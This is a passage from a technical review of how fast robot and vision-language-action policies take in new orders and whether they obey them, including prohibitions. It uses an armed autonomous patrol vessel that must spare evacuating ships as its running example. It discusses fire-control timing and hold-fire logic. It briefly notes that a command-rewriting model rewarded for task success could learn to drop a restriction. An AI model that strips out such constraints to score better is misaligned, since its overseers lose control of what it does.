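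The fourth step matters most for a new order. The large model's input begins with the instruction, and the keys and values of each later frame depend on what came before it. If the system only appended new frames, the keys and values of the old frames would still reflect the old instruction. Rebuilding them gets the new instruction to the action expert within about a tick. Tests with instructions that change mid-task are needed to show whether the car then behaves differently.

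Between updates, the cache can be up to three ticks, or 150 milliseconds, behind the current frame. To prepare the expert for this, Li and colleagues hid a random number of the most recent frames from the cache during training, sometimes leaving only the instruction, so the expert had to rely on the current image for the missing information. This reduced its waypoint error from 0.037 to 0.031 metres even in tests where the cache was fully up to date.

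On 32 short routes in the town where the expert had trained, the results were mixed:

| Measure | LMDrive | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 37.0% | 94.0% |
| Driving score (completion, reduced for infractions) | 28.8 | 32.9 |
| Departures from the route, per km | 25.0 | 4.3 |
| Collisions with fixed objects, per km | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Collisions with vehicles, per km | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The new system followed its instructions much better than LMDrive but hit other vehicles three and a half times as often per kilometre. It also drove further. At these rates, on a one-kilometre route, LMDrive would have about 1.2 vehicle collisions in the 370 metres it covers on average, and the new system would have about 10.5. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the car now reaching traffic it hasn't learned to handle. A patrol vessel could improve in the same uneven way. If better control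 brings it alongside more ships, it will encounter more evacuations, and its success rate at interception doesn't measure how it handles them.

To isolate the effect of control rate, the researchers also ran the new expert at LMDrive's slower rate. Route completion was 82.1%, so the expert itself accounted for 45 of the 57 percentage points gained and fresh control on every tick for only 12. Fresh control, which used the current image 20 times a second, did reduce red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But the car still often broke this rule, which is about as close as driving gets to a standing order with a visible trigger.

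These results all come from simulation, with two runs for each main result and one for the slower-rate test. On routes several kilometres long in another town, the new system completed 85.4% of the distance but incurred so many penalties that it scored 2.96. LMDrive scored higher, at 5.98, largely because it stood still.

### Action chunks and the longest wait

Many fast controllers predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions, and carry out some or all of it before predicting again. Chunks keep the robot's motion smooth and let it keep acting while the model computes. However, actions already in the queue are based on an older scene and an older order. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz, which lasts one second.

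The longest wait before a new order affects the vessel's movements is

$$D_{\max} = T + L + Q$$

where $T$ is the time between the starts of two slow passes, $L$ is how long a pass takes, and $Q$ is how long the queued actions last. Suppose the slow reasoner starts a pass 8 times a second, each pass takes 100 milliseconds, and the fast controller queues half a second of actions. In the worst case, the order arrives just after a pass has begun. It waits 125 milliseconds for the next pass and another 100 for the result, which reaches the fast controller just after it has filled its queue. The total is $125 + 100 + 500 = 725$ milliseconds. (The fast controller can compute its next chunk while the queue runs down, so its own computing time adds nothing here.)

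At forty knots, the patrol vessel travels about 15 metres in that time. An order that arrives at a random moment waits about 410 milliseconds on average, because the current interval is typically half over and the queue half empty.

The queue accounts for more than two-thirds of the worst-case wait, so shortening it would help more than speeding up the slow reasoner. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), which concerns agents that play video games, shows that the queue has to last at least as long as it takes to compute the next chunk, or the agent runs out of actions. Any extra length delays the agent's first response to new evidence. If the vessel's fast controller needs 50 milliseconds to compute each chunk and queues no more than 50 milliseconds of actions, the longest wait falls to 275 milliseconds.

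*Real-time chunking* gets close to that minimum. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the controller computes its next chunk while carrying out the current one. It freezes only the actions that will certainly run before the computation ends, and regenerates the rest to follow on from them. For $\pi_0$, a widely used robot model, this shortens the reaction time from the full second of a chunk to about 50 to 70 milliseconds. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved some of the work into training by simulating the delay during training. Their robots built boxes and made espresso as well and as fast as with the original method, with less computation.

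In *Leave No Observation Behind*, Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) keep the queue and add a small network that uses the latest image to adjust each action just before the robot carries it out. This should help a vessel respond to a boat that drifts across its path. It would help less with a new order, because the small network receives the image, the planned action and some features from the main policy, but not the instruction.

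A designer can also leave the decision to fire out of the chunk. The controller plans steering half a second ahead to keep it smooth, but firing doesn't need to be smooth. If the controller decides whether to fire at every step and checks a "hold fire" setting each time, the queue delays only changes to the vessel's movements.

### Working with old context

Wang, Zhao and colleagues distinguish two delays. Inference-execution staleness is the time from an observation to the action computed from it. Context staleness is the age of the slow model's result when the fast model uses it. Their humanoid system, DASH, runs the two models independently. On a consumer graphics card, the slow model took 53 milliseconds per pass with 0.8 billion parameters and 193 with 8 billion. The fast path took 50 milliseconds with either slow model, so the robot kept acting at 20 Hz. When the fast and slow models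 ran one after the other, the robot acted at 9.7 Hz with the smaller slow model and 4.1 Hz with the larger one.

Across 50 simulated tasks, running the models independently did slightly worse than running them in sequence at three of the four model sizes and equally well at the fourth. After the models were trained on deliberately mismatched pairs of old context and new images, running them independently did better at all four sizes, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Each figure comes from 250 episodes, so differences that small could be partly luck. On a real robot, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick up and place objects, and the sequential version succeeded in 16 of 24. The two also joined successive chunks differently, which the researchers consider the main reason for the gap.

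Giving the fast model its own image encoder had a larger effect, raising success from 55.0% to 69.5% with the slow model frozen, which shows that the fast model needs direct visual input from the current scene.

The slow model can also reduce the delay by passing on results before it has finished. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that follows directions through rooms full of walking people. As an 8-billion-parameter model generates each token of its answer, the system compresses the hidden states from the model's middle layers into eight vectors and sends them to the planner immediately. The average delay per update fell from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds, and the robot reached its goal in 34.8% of attempts instead of 24.8%. The rate of collisions with people barely changed, from 29.7% to 29.3%.

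Streaming also risks having the planner act on an unfinished answer, which matters more for restraints than for directions. If the model is halfway through working out whether a ship is evacuating, the planner receives early hidden states that reflect only a provisional conclusion. A designer could let the vessel steer on partial answers but fire only once the answer is complete.

Hu and colleagues also ran each navigation method twice, once with the simulator paused during computation and once with people continuing to walk. Every method did worse without the pause. NaVid, a model that navigates from video, fell from 36.4% to 25.4%. Many navigation benchmarks pause the simulator during computation, so a good score on one is weak evidence about a controller for a moving ship.

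Other systems update the old context instead of replacing it. *AHA-WAM* (2026) adjusts the slow planner's stored result to fit the latest image without running the planner again. *FutureRTC* (2026) forecasts what the robot will see when the next chunk begins, using an old image and the actions the robot has already committed to. Wang, Yang and colleagues train SWIFT's slow model to anticipate the next two seconds of traffic. The model starts an update every second and takes about 0.94 seconds to finish, so the forecast just covers the time until the next result arrives.

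These methods work well when motion continues as before, as with a car in the next lane or the robot's own arm. An evacuation often breaks from what came before. If the last image the slow model processed shows a crew at its guns, a forecast for two seconds later will probably still place them there.

The obvious alternative, updating the slow model more often, uses up the computing time that the two speeds were supposed to save. *UniFS* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) eases this trade-off by refreshing the early layers of a single model at every step and the deeper ones less often, which cut the average computing time from 36.5 to 17.8 milliseconds. In a design like this, a new order would reach the deepest layers last, unless its arrival forced every layer to refresh, as a changed instruction does in the driving system.

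### The order can wait, but the evacuation can't

The slow reasoner's delay hardly matters for most standing orders. If "do not engage evacuating vessels" is in force for six hours and takes effect 725 milliseconds late, it is missing for about 0.003% of that time. An operator can remove even this gap by loading the order before the vessel leaves harbour.

The order itself can arrive slowly, but the vessel needs to detect the evacuation that triggers it at the fast rate. The crew of the burning ship may start to leave at any moment, including just as the patrol vessel is about to fire. A gun with the Phalanx's rate of 75 rounds a second fires about 54 rounds in 725 milliseconds.

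The slow reasoner can prepare for this by translating the order when it arrives, setting the fast controller to watch for boats in the water and people on the ship's side, and to hold fire if it detects them. A small detector can then check every new camera image without waiting for the slow reasoner. Urgent orders, above all "cease fire", should go directly to the fast controller as a setting it has trained on.

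This arrangement works only if somebody has built a detector for the trigger. A commander may write an order about something no detector covers, such as ships flying an improvised signal. The slow reasoner then has to judge each scene itself, and its verdicts should expire. With a pass starting every 125 milliseconds and taking 100, the newest verdict is based on an image between 100 and 225 milliseconds old. The designer could therefore allow the vessel to fire only on a verdict of "not evacuating" from an image less than 250 milliseconds old, and a separate checker could enforce the limit. But a verdict of "evacuating" should stand until an officer clears the ship.

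Under this rule, the vessel holds fire whenever the slow reasoner stalls. That would happen fairly often if the reasoner's timing were like the streaming system's, which averaged 185 milliseconds per update but took 1.03 seconds at worst. The rule also can't account for an evacuation that begins after the last image, but it limits that gap to a quarter of a second plus the flight time of the shells if the slow reasoner recognises what the image shows.

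## Do language-guided robot policies do what they are told?

An order can reach a policy's input on time and still have no effect on what it does. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Several complete more than 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard test in which a simulated robot arm moves bowls, bottles and groceries around a table. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO's ten "Object" tasks. The success rate of one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 98.4% to 98.2%.

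### Changing the words in a fixed scene

Researchers test whether an instruction affects a robot's behavior by changing the words while keeping the scene the same. If the new instruction means the same as the old one, the robot should do the same thing. If it names a different object, the robot should go for that object. If it is blank or impossible, the robot has no good reason to carry out the original task. Success after a rewording that keeps the meaning is ambiguous, because a policy that understands both instructions and a policy that uses neither get the same score.

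*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. The original LIBERO benchmark's test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and goals of its training tasks and shift the objects almost imperceptibly. LIBERO-PRO varies the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings, with 50 episodes per task. Models that had scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to 0% in some of these conditions, mainly when objects moved or the task changed. When the researchers replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. Both examples come from individual runs, and the paper doesn't measure how often either behavior occurs.

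*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenVLA, three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than any other change except a new background. For OpenVLA-OFT the drop was only 15.6 points. But when the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The relatively small drops from rewording therefore did not show a good command of language.

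*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to existing LIBERO scenes, all checked to be physically possible, and tests policies on these and 40 original tasks, with 20 runs of each. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 93.8% of the original runs and 21.4% of the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of runs when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and in none of the 260 runs when only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and the smaller SmolVLA scored between 2.7% and 8.6% on the new tasks, but they completed fewer than half of the original ones, so some of their failures may come from poor handling of objects.

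A robot that fails a new task may have understood the instruction and fumbled. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, separates the two by also counting how often the robot does the *old* task instead. It has 50 new tasks in familiar scenes, with 50 trials of each. The table gives average success rates, with the first two columns from ordinary LIBERO and the last two from LIBERO-CF:

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
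|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A fourth model, X-VLA, did the new task in 13.8% of trials and the old one in 39.3%. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from 15 of the scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40% for the three models in the table. The arms could often carry out the new instructions, but tended to go to the familiar object when it was present.

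### Which words matter, and when

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICBench, a benchmark of impossible instructions, such as a request for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, or for a bottle to go under a cabinet that has no space beneath it. Across 30 LIBERO tasks, $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task. Their success rate on it was at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of model, task group and type of contradiction.

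This is weaker evidence of blindness than it first appears. A helpful person asked for a white bowl might hand over the black one, and nothing suggests that these models had learned to decline. Putting the bottle *on* the cabinet when told to put it *under* the cabinet is a clearer mistake.

Results on LIBERO's "Goal" tasks also show that the models use some of the words. All ten tasks share one scene, and OpenVLA-OFT completes only 10% of them without an instruction but 90% to 98% with an impossible one. It must be getting the task from the sentence, probably from the main nouns, while the colours and prepositions have little effect. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, and also found that they respond selectively. Blank instructions and changed directions strongly affected the part that generates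 actions, while rephrasing and references to absent objects had comparatively little effect.

The restriction in "do not engage evacuating vessels" depends on "not" and "evacuating". A policy that responded mainly to "engage" and "vessels" would do nearly the opposite of what it was told.

In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the LIBERO instructions into nine other languages and tested OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$. Average success fell by 30 to 50 percentage points, depending on the language, but results differed greatly between groups of tasks. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6% on the Object tasks and 15.2% on the Goal tasks. The model does just as well on the Object tasks with no instruction, so its score there isn't evidence that it understands French.

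The researchers also measured when the words matter during a task. At each step $t$ they calculated

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}}}$$

where $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ is how strongly the action responds to small changes in the model's representation of the words, and $g_t^{\text{vis}}$ is the same for the image. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The ratio is high at certain steps and low at the rest. The steps with high ratios tend to be those where a translated instruction pushes the model furthest from its behaviour in English, and they account for most of the failures. Dong and colleagues improved results substantially by correcting the model's internal state at those steps alone, using states recorded during similar English runs. That correction needs a stock of successful English runs to draw on, which a newly invented order would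 not have.

*ReSteer* (2026) reports that instructions tend to have the least influence near decisions, such as when the robot is approaching an object or preparing to put it down. It also found policies whose actions changed with the instruction but did not follow it, so a change in behaviour is necessary but not sufficient evidence of obedience. For the patrol vessel, the order's influence in the second before the gun fires matters far more than its influence on steering over a whole mission.

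### Why training teaches a policy to ignore the words

Suppose a patrol vessel's training set contains only two scenes, with 100 recordings of each:

| Scene | Instruction | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour mouth, with a tanker to the left and a hostile boat to the right | "Escort the tanker" | Turn left |
| Open water, with a tanker to the left and a hostile boat to the right | "Intercept the boat" | Turn right |

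The intended rule is to find the ship that the instruction names and turn towards it. But two other rules also match all 200 recordings, so training can't distinguish them from the intended one. One is to turn left in the harbour and right in open water, which ignores the instruction. The other is to turn left for *escort* and right for *intercept*, which ignores the picture. The three rules differ only when somebody orders "intercept the boat" in the harbour, or when the boat appears on the left.

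Both *LangForce* (2026) and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) express the problem as an inequality. For an action $a$, an instruction $\ell$ and a picture $v$,

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction is once the picture is known. $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction then helps predict the action. In the two-scene dataset, the picture reveals the instruction, so both are zero. If each scene came with both instructions equally often, $H(\ell \mid v)$ would be 1 bit, and a policy using only the picture would be wrong half the time. If one instruction made up 99% of the recordings of each scene, $H(\ell \mid v)$ would be about 0.08 bits, and that policy would be right 99% of the time.

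According to *APT* (2026), training drifts towards the picture-only policy because it is simpler and scores almost as well. The inequality shows only that ignoring the words barely lowers the score on the training data, not that this drift must happen. *PerturBot* (2026) points out that more data of the same kind won't help. Even ten thousand recordings of the two scenes would leave the three rules tied.

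The pattern of results fits this explanation. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing language from the policy cut success on the Goal tasks from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what guessing among ten tasks would give. The other task groups lost at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where each scene identifies its task, success rose by about 2.7 points. One result that doesn't fit comes from Fei and colleagues, who report that OpenVLA-OFT without instructions did significantly worse only on LIBERO's "Long" tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found by far the largest drop on Goal.

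Real models have learned both of the wrong rules in the example. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. When the instruction named a new object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's usual task began. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and, in most runs, $\pi_{0.5}$ responded to the words, but went to where the named object had stood in training. A vessel with this second fault might respond to "escort the tanker" by heading for the anchorage where tankers lay in its training data.

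### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to train on several instructions for each scene. Hou and Zhao trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on their new tasks. With one task, success rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. With five, it rose from 0% to 28%. With 16, it fell from 26.2% to 6.2%, because the model lost behaviours from the original tasks that happened to work on some of the new ones. Adding the 40 original tasks to those 16 brought success back to 27.5%, about the same as before the further training.

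Hou and Zhao used one consumer graphics card, adjusted only a small part of the network and ran five or ten trials per task in these comparisons. Their experiment shows that a small amount of varied data has little effect, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a large training run included varied data from the start. Fang and colleagues had some success with very little varied data on a real arm. They started with 20 recordings of one main task in each scene and none of the alternatives. Adding two recordings of each of four alternative tasks raised success on those alternatives from 3 to 22 out of 40 trials.

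### Strengthening the words at run time

Other remedies change the network's calculations as it runs, without retraining it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adjust the model's attention weights. A few tokens often receive far more attention than their content warrants. The method finds these among the text tokens, cuts their attention to 60%, and redistributes the rest among the other text tokens.

On the Goal tasks, this lowered the rate at which $\pi_0$ completed its task despite being given an impossible position, such as "under the cabinet", from 76.4% to 36.4%. For OpenVLA-OFT the rate fell from 90.2% to 58.4%, but for $\pi_{0.5}$ it rose slightly, from 93.6% to 96.2%. Ordinary performance barely changed for most models and tasks. Even in the best case, the robot carried out more than a third of the tasks it should have abandoned. ICBench also measures only whether the robot fails an impossible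 task, not whether it can do a different task correctly. In the one real-robot test, the arm hovered or grasped at nothing, which would be fairly safe over a table but is not an option for a vessel moving at forty knots.

Fang and colleagues instead run the policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

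Suppose a vessel ought to turn left, but its policy would set the rudder 10 degrees right without the order and 4 degrees right with it. The order shifts the rudder 6 degrees left, which isn't enough. Multiplying that shift by $\omega = 1.5$, the setting for $\pi_{0.5}$, puts the rudder at $10 - 9 = 1$ degree right. With $\omega = 3$, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it is 8 degrees left. If the order makes no difference, no value of $\omega$ will help, and large values make the robot clumsy.

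On LIBERO-CF, the method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when the comparison was a separately trained picture-only policy. The second version still did the old task in 36.2% of trials. On a real arm, average success rose by 17.2 points, but when told to take the left-hand of three cups, the robot reached for the familiar middle one in 7 of 10 trials, down from 8. Computing each action chunk took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

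The gains are modest partly because an instruction can influence an action in two conflicting ways. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the words affect the action both directly and through the image, where they help pick out the named object. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 simulated runs with the object moved from its training place. The arm reached the object 29 times with both routes open, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the image route blocked. The direct route carries the location memorised in training, so amplifying the effect of the whole instruction strengthens that error as well as the correction from the image.

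The method therefore strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. On LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks with moved objects, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without extra training, though most attempts still failed. It also relies on the model being able to find the named object, which $\pi_0$ could not do after the object moved.

### Finding words that work

An operator who can't change the policy can try rewording the command. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to rewrite commands for a frozen VLA, rewarding it whenever the robot completed the task. The rewriting model learned to describe what the camera would show, for example by calling a champagne glass "the tall white glass". On a benchmark of signs and symbols, average success rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for $\pi_0$ and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA.

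In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) reword the command as the scene changes. Their system improved $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance in familiar surroundings by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. Rewording sometimes made things worse, so they added a predictor of whether it would help and set its threshold using held-out cases where rewording had done harm. In cases where rewording would do harm, the rate at which the system reworded the command fell from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation and from 61.1% to 2.2% on the real arm. The guarantee behind these figures holds only for situations like those used to set the threshold, and rewording cannot give the VLA a skill it lacks.

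These systems have a worse problem with standing orders because they are rewarded for completing tasks. If leaving out "unless the ship is evacuating" made interceptions succeed more often, training would favour leaving it out. When Jeong and colleagues' system does not reword a command, the robot acts on the original. A vessel would need to receive the restriction through a separate input that the rewriter cannot edit.

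### From a table-top to a strait

Nearly all these results come from simulated arms at a table. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and developers had fine-tuned them on LIBERO's few thousand recordings, which encourages memorisation. The real-robot trials are small, with ten attempts per instruction in Fang and colleagues' tests. *Spa-Bench* (2026), which uses real robots throughout, also found that VLAs could often make the required movements but had trouble with instructions that depended on positions, sizes or counting. Newer models handle rewording better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions, although a model that ignored the words could also do well on that test.

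*Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva et al., 2026) tested the closest case to a moving platform, a simulated household robot that travels to objects and carries them elsewhere. Its success rate fell from 98.3% to 83.7% when ordinary people paraphrased the commands, and to 46.2% when an irrelevant remark about another object's location was placed next to the command. Radio traffic is full of such remarks. Giving the vessel its order as a fixed setting would avoid both problems, but a policy can learn to ignore a setting as easily as it can learn to ignore a sentence.

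The percentages won't carry over to a vessel, but the cause probably will, because it depends on the training data rather than the tabletop setting. If every recording came from patrols under the same order to spare evacuating ships, a policy that ignores the order and uses only the camera image might still spare them. The commander would then be unable to change the policy's behavior by changing the order, and might not find out until trying. If the recordings came from before the order existed, such a policy would attack evacuating ships.

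The instructions in these benchmarks also call for immediate action, whereas a standing order forbids an action for hours and rarely applies. LangGap does not test negated instructions. But the benchmarks' basic method also works for a restraint. Suppose the patrol vessel holds fire in 97 of 100 simulated approaches to an evacuating ship with the order in force, and in 96 of the same 100 approaches without it. The vessel's record looks good, but the order contributes almost nothing to it.

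## Do robot policies obey prohibitions and orders that change mid-task?

A prohibition such as "do not engage evacuating vessels" may arrive, or begin to apply, when the controlled vessel is already halfway through an attack. Recent experiments test prohibitions and mid-task changes separately. Policies with ordinary training are very bad at obeying prohibitions and at switching tasks. Extra training fixes much of both problems, but for prohibitions the evidence covers only orders that the trainers knew in advance.

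### Being told what not to do

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, a set of ten simulated scenarios for a two-armed robot. Each scenario pairs ordinary instructions with negated ones, such as "pick up the drink that is not red". The robot succeeds only if it finishes the task and respects every exclusion. After training on ordinary instructions alone, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 92.8% of the ordinary tasks but only 2.6% of the negated ones. Two other models, $\pi_0$ and GR00T, completed 15.4% and 1.1% of the negated tasks.

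A policy as skilled as $\pi_{0.5}$ that chose at random between a permitted and a forbidden object would have scored about 46%. $\pi_{0.5}$'s score of 2.6% suggests that it usually went for the forbidden object, perhaps because the instruction names it. However, the scores don't distinguish robots that did the forbidden thing from robots that fumbled or did nothing, and that difference is crucial when testing whether a policy obeys a prohibition.

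A real robot arm did little better when Li, Sun and colleagues tested it on five household prohibitions, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 31 of 250 attempts (12.4%), compared with 229 of 250 for ordinary instructions. When told to put a bowl, but not the stainless-steel one, in the microwave, it failed every time.

### Steering a prohibition towards something permitted

The remedy, NegaAlign, trains the policy to treat a prohibition much as it would treat an instruction to do something permitted:

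1. For each prohibition, a person lists the instructions that would comply with it and the one it rules out. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", placing the fries or the hamburger complies.
2. A frozen copy of the policy processes one camera image twice, with a complying instruction and with the forbidden one. The parts of the image that it represents most differently are mostly the objects in question.
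3. Small new layers inside the network change its representation $h$ of each word in the instruction to $\tilde{h} = h + g\,\Delta h$. Training pushes $g$ towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for ordinary ones, which therefore pass through almost unchanged.
4. Training adjusts the new layers until the policy, given the prohibition, represents those parts of the image as it would under the complying instruction.

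With NegaAlign, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 88.5% of NegaBench's negated tasks and 88.8% of negated tasks on the real arm. It did about as well as before on ordinary instructions. It still handed over a knife when asked for one, so it had not just learned to avoid knives. But when told to hand over a piece of tableware other than the knife, it failed in 13 of 50 attempts.

The fourth step was essential, as success on negated tasks was only 21.4% without it. Li, Sun and colleagues also found, as earlier experiments on $\pi_{0.5}$ had, that the words influence the robot's actions mainly through the image. Correcting only the network's representation of the sentence may therefore change the robot's behaviour little.

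Training on 800 recordings of a simulated robot obeying prohibitions worked equally well, at 88.6%, but took 180 hours instead of under five. These policies can learn to obey prohibitions if their training data includes examples.

NegaAlign's main limit is that it was trained and tested on the same prohibitions, 13 in simulation and five on the real arm. Li, Sun and colleagues set out to adapt a policy to a given set of prohibitions, and they report no test on new ones. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy would obey a commander's new order.

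The method also needs an alternative action to steer towards. A robot told not to pick the red drink can pick the green one, but a vessel told not to engage an evacuating ship might shadow it, choose another target or wait. The trainer would have to decide which of these the vessel should do when given that order.

### Having a second model rewrite the order

A simpler approach is to have another model turn the prohibition into a positive command. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that looked at the scene and rewrote each instruction before $\pi_{0.5}$ received it. The table gives success rates on negated instructions:

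| Kind of exclusion | Example | $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | With rewriting | With NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any food except the chips | 3.5% | 52.0% | 77.5% |
| Attribute | The drink that is not red | 0.5% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Comparison | The cup, but not the nearest one | 7.0% | 25.5% | 78.0% |
| Destination | The tomato, but not into the box | 0.0% | 60.5% | 93.5% |
| Several at once | A dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest | 2.0% | 46.5% | 98.8% |

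The high score in the last row is partly an artefact of the dumbbell scene, where the red dumbbell is also the biggest. A policy that follows either exclusion therefore satisfies both.

Rewriting instructions worked well when the answer was a visible colour. In other cases, the rewriter sometimes dropped the prohibition, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". Rewriting also lowered the success rate on ordinary instructions from 92.8% to 71.6%, because those went through the rewriter too.

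The comparison is somewhat unfair to rewriting, because NegaAlign had trained on the same sentences used in the test, whereas the rewriter was an unmodified model with only two billion parameters. A larger model would probably drop fewer exclusions, and it could try to rewrite an order that nobody had foreseen. But it would be slower, and this system calls the rewriter every time the policy requests a new chunk of actions. For a standing order, it would be safer to rewrite once, when the order arrives, and have a person check the result.

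### When the scene changes during an action

NegaBench's prohibitions apply from the robot's first movement, whereas the patrol vessel's order applies only once a crew gets into lifeboats, whatever the vessel is doing then.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how policies cope with a sudden change. They ran each simulated task twice with identical actions until the gripper neared its target, then changed one thing in the second run, such as the target's position, the camera angle or the lighting. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points over 8,000 pairs of runs. Moving the target caused the largest drop for eleven of them.

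Two runs can't show whether the robot suffered because the world was different or because it changed at a bad moment. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, added a third run to separate these. The benchmark uses CALVIN, a simulator in which an arm carries out five instructions in a row. The three runs are identical until the affected instruction begins:

- In the *Base* run, nothing changes.
- In the *Pre* run, the change is in place when the instruction begins.
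- In the *Mid* run, the same change arrives while the arm is moving.

If $B$, $P$ and $M$ are the success rates in the three runs, then

$$M - B = (P - B) + (M - P)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the changed world, and the second is the effect of meeting the change mid-movement. Across ten policies, the averages were $-6.9 = -9.3 + 2.4$ percentage points. Each policy lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points overall. These averages understate the loss in cases where a change occurred, because the change could be applied in only 45% to 81% of a policy's cases and the rest counted as unchanged.

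The type of change mattered more than its timing. Changes to what the robot saw, such as camera noise or new lighting, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they came mid-movement than when they were there from the start. For physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, Pakdamansavoji found no detectable effect of timing. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one than if nothing had changed.

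A late visual change does less harm, apparently because the robot has already made progress on the instruction. When Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the visual change in place, the advantage of a late change disappeared for all ten policies.

That advantage could endanger an evacuating crew. If smoke drifts across the camera when the vessel is well into an attack, its progress so far would help it complete the attack, but an evacuation requires it to abandon its task. Both benchmarks reward the robot for finishing its original task despite the change, so a high score is not evidence that a policy would stop.

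### When the order changes during an action

An operator may also replace the instruction while the robot is moving. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, tested this in LIBERO's "Goal" scene by giving a new instruction before the arm touched anything, while it was in contact with an object, or after it had finished handling it:

| Policy | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After |
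|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues' own policy, SwitchVLA, receives both the previous and the current instruction and predicts whether the gripper is in contact with an object. It then chooses between continuing, undoing what it has done, and moving to the starting position for the new task. The researchers taught it to undo actions by playing existing recordings backwards, so they needed no new ones. When the instruction changed during contact, SwitchVLA switched tasks successfully 95.1% and 96.5% of the time on two real robot workstations, while $\pi_0$ never did.

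The scoring somewhat favours SwitchVLA. A switch counted as successful only if the robot also handled the interrupted task as SwitchVLA prescribes, for example by putting an object back before starting the new instruction. Another policy might have dropped the object, carried out the new order and still failed the test.

Undoing an action is also more practical for a robot arm, which can retrace its path and put a box back on the table, than for a vessel. A vessel at forty knots can't retrace its track or recall a shell it has fired. The nearest equivalent is to turn away, which is possible only if the vessel's earlier course left enough room.

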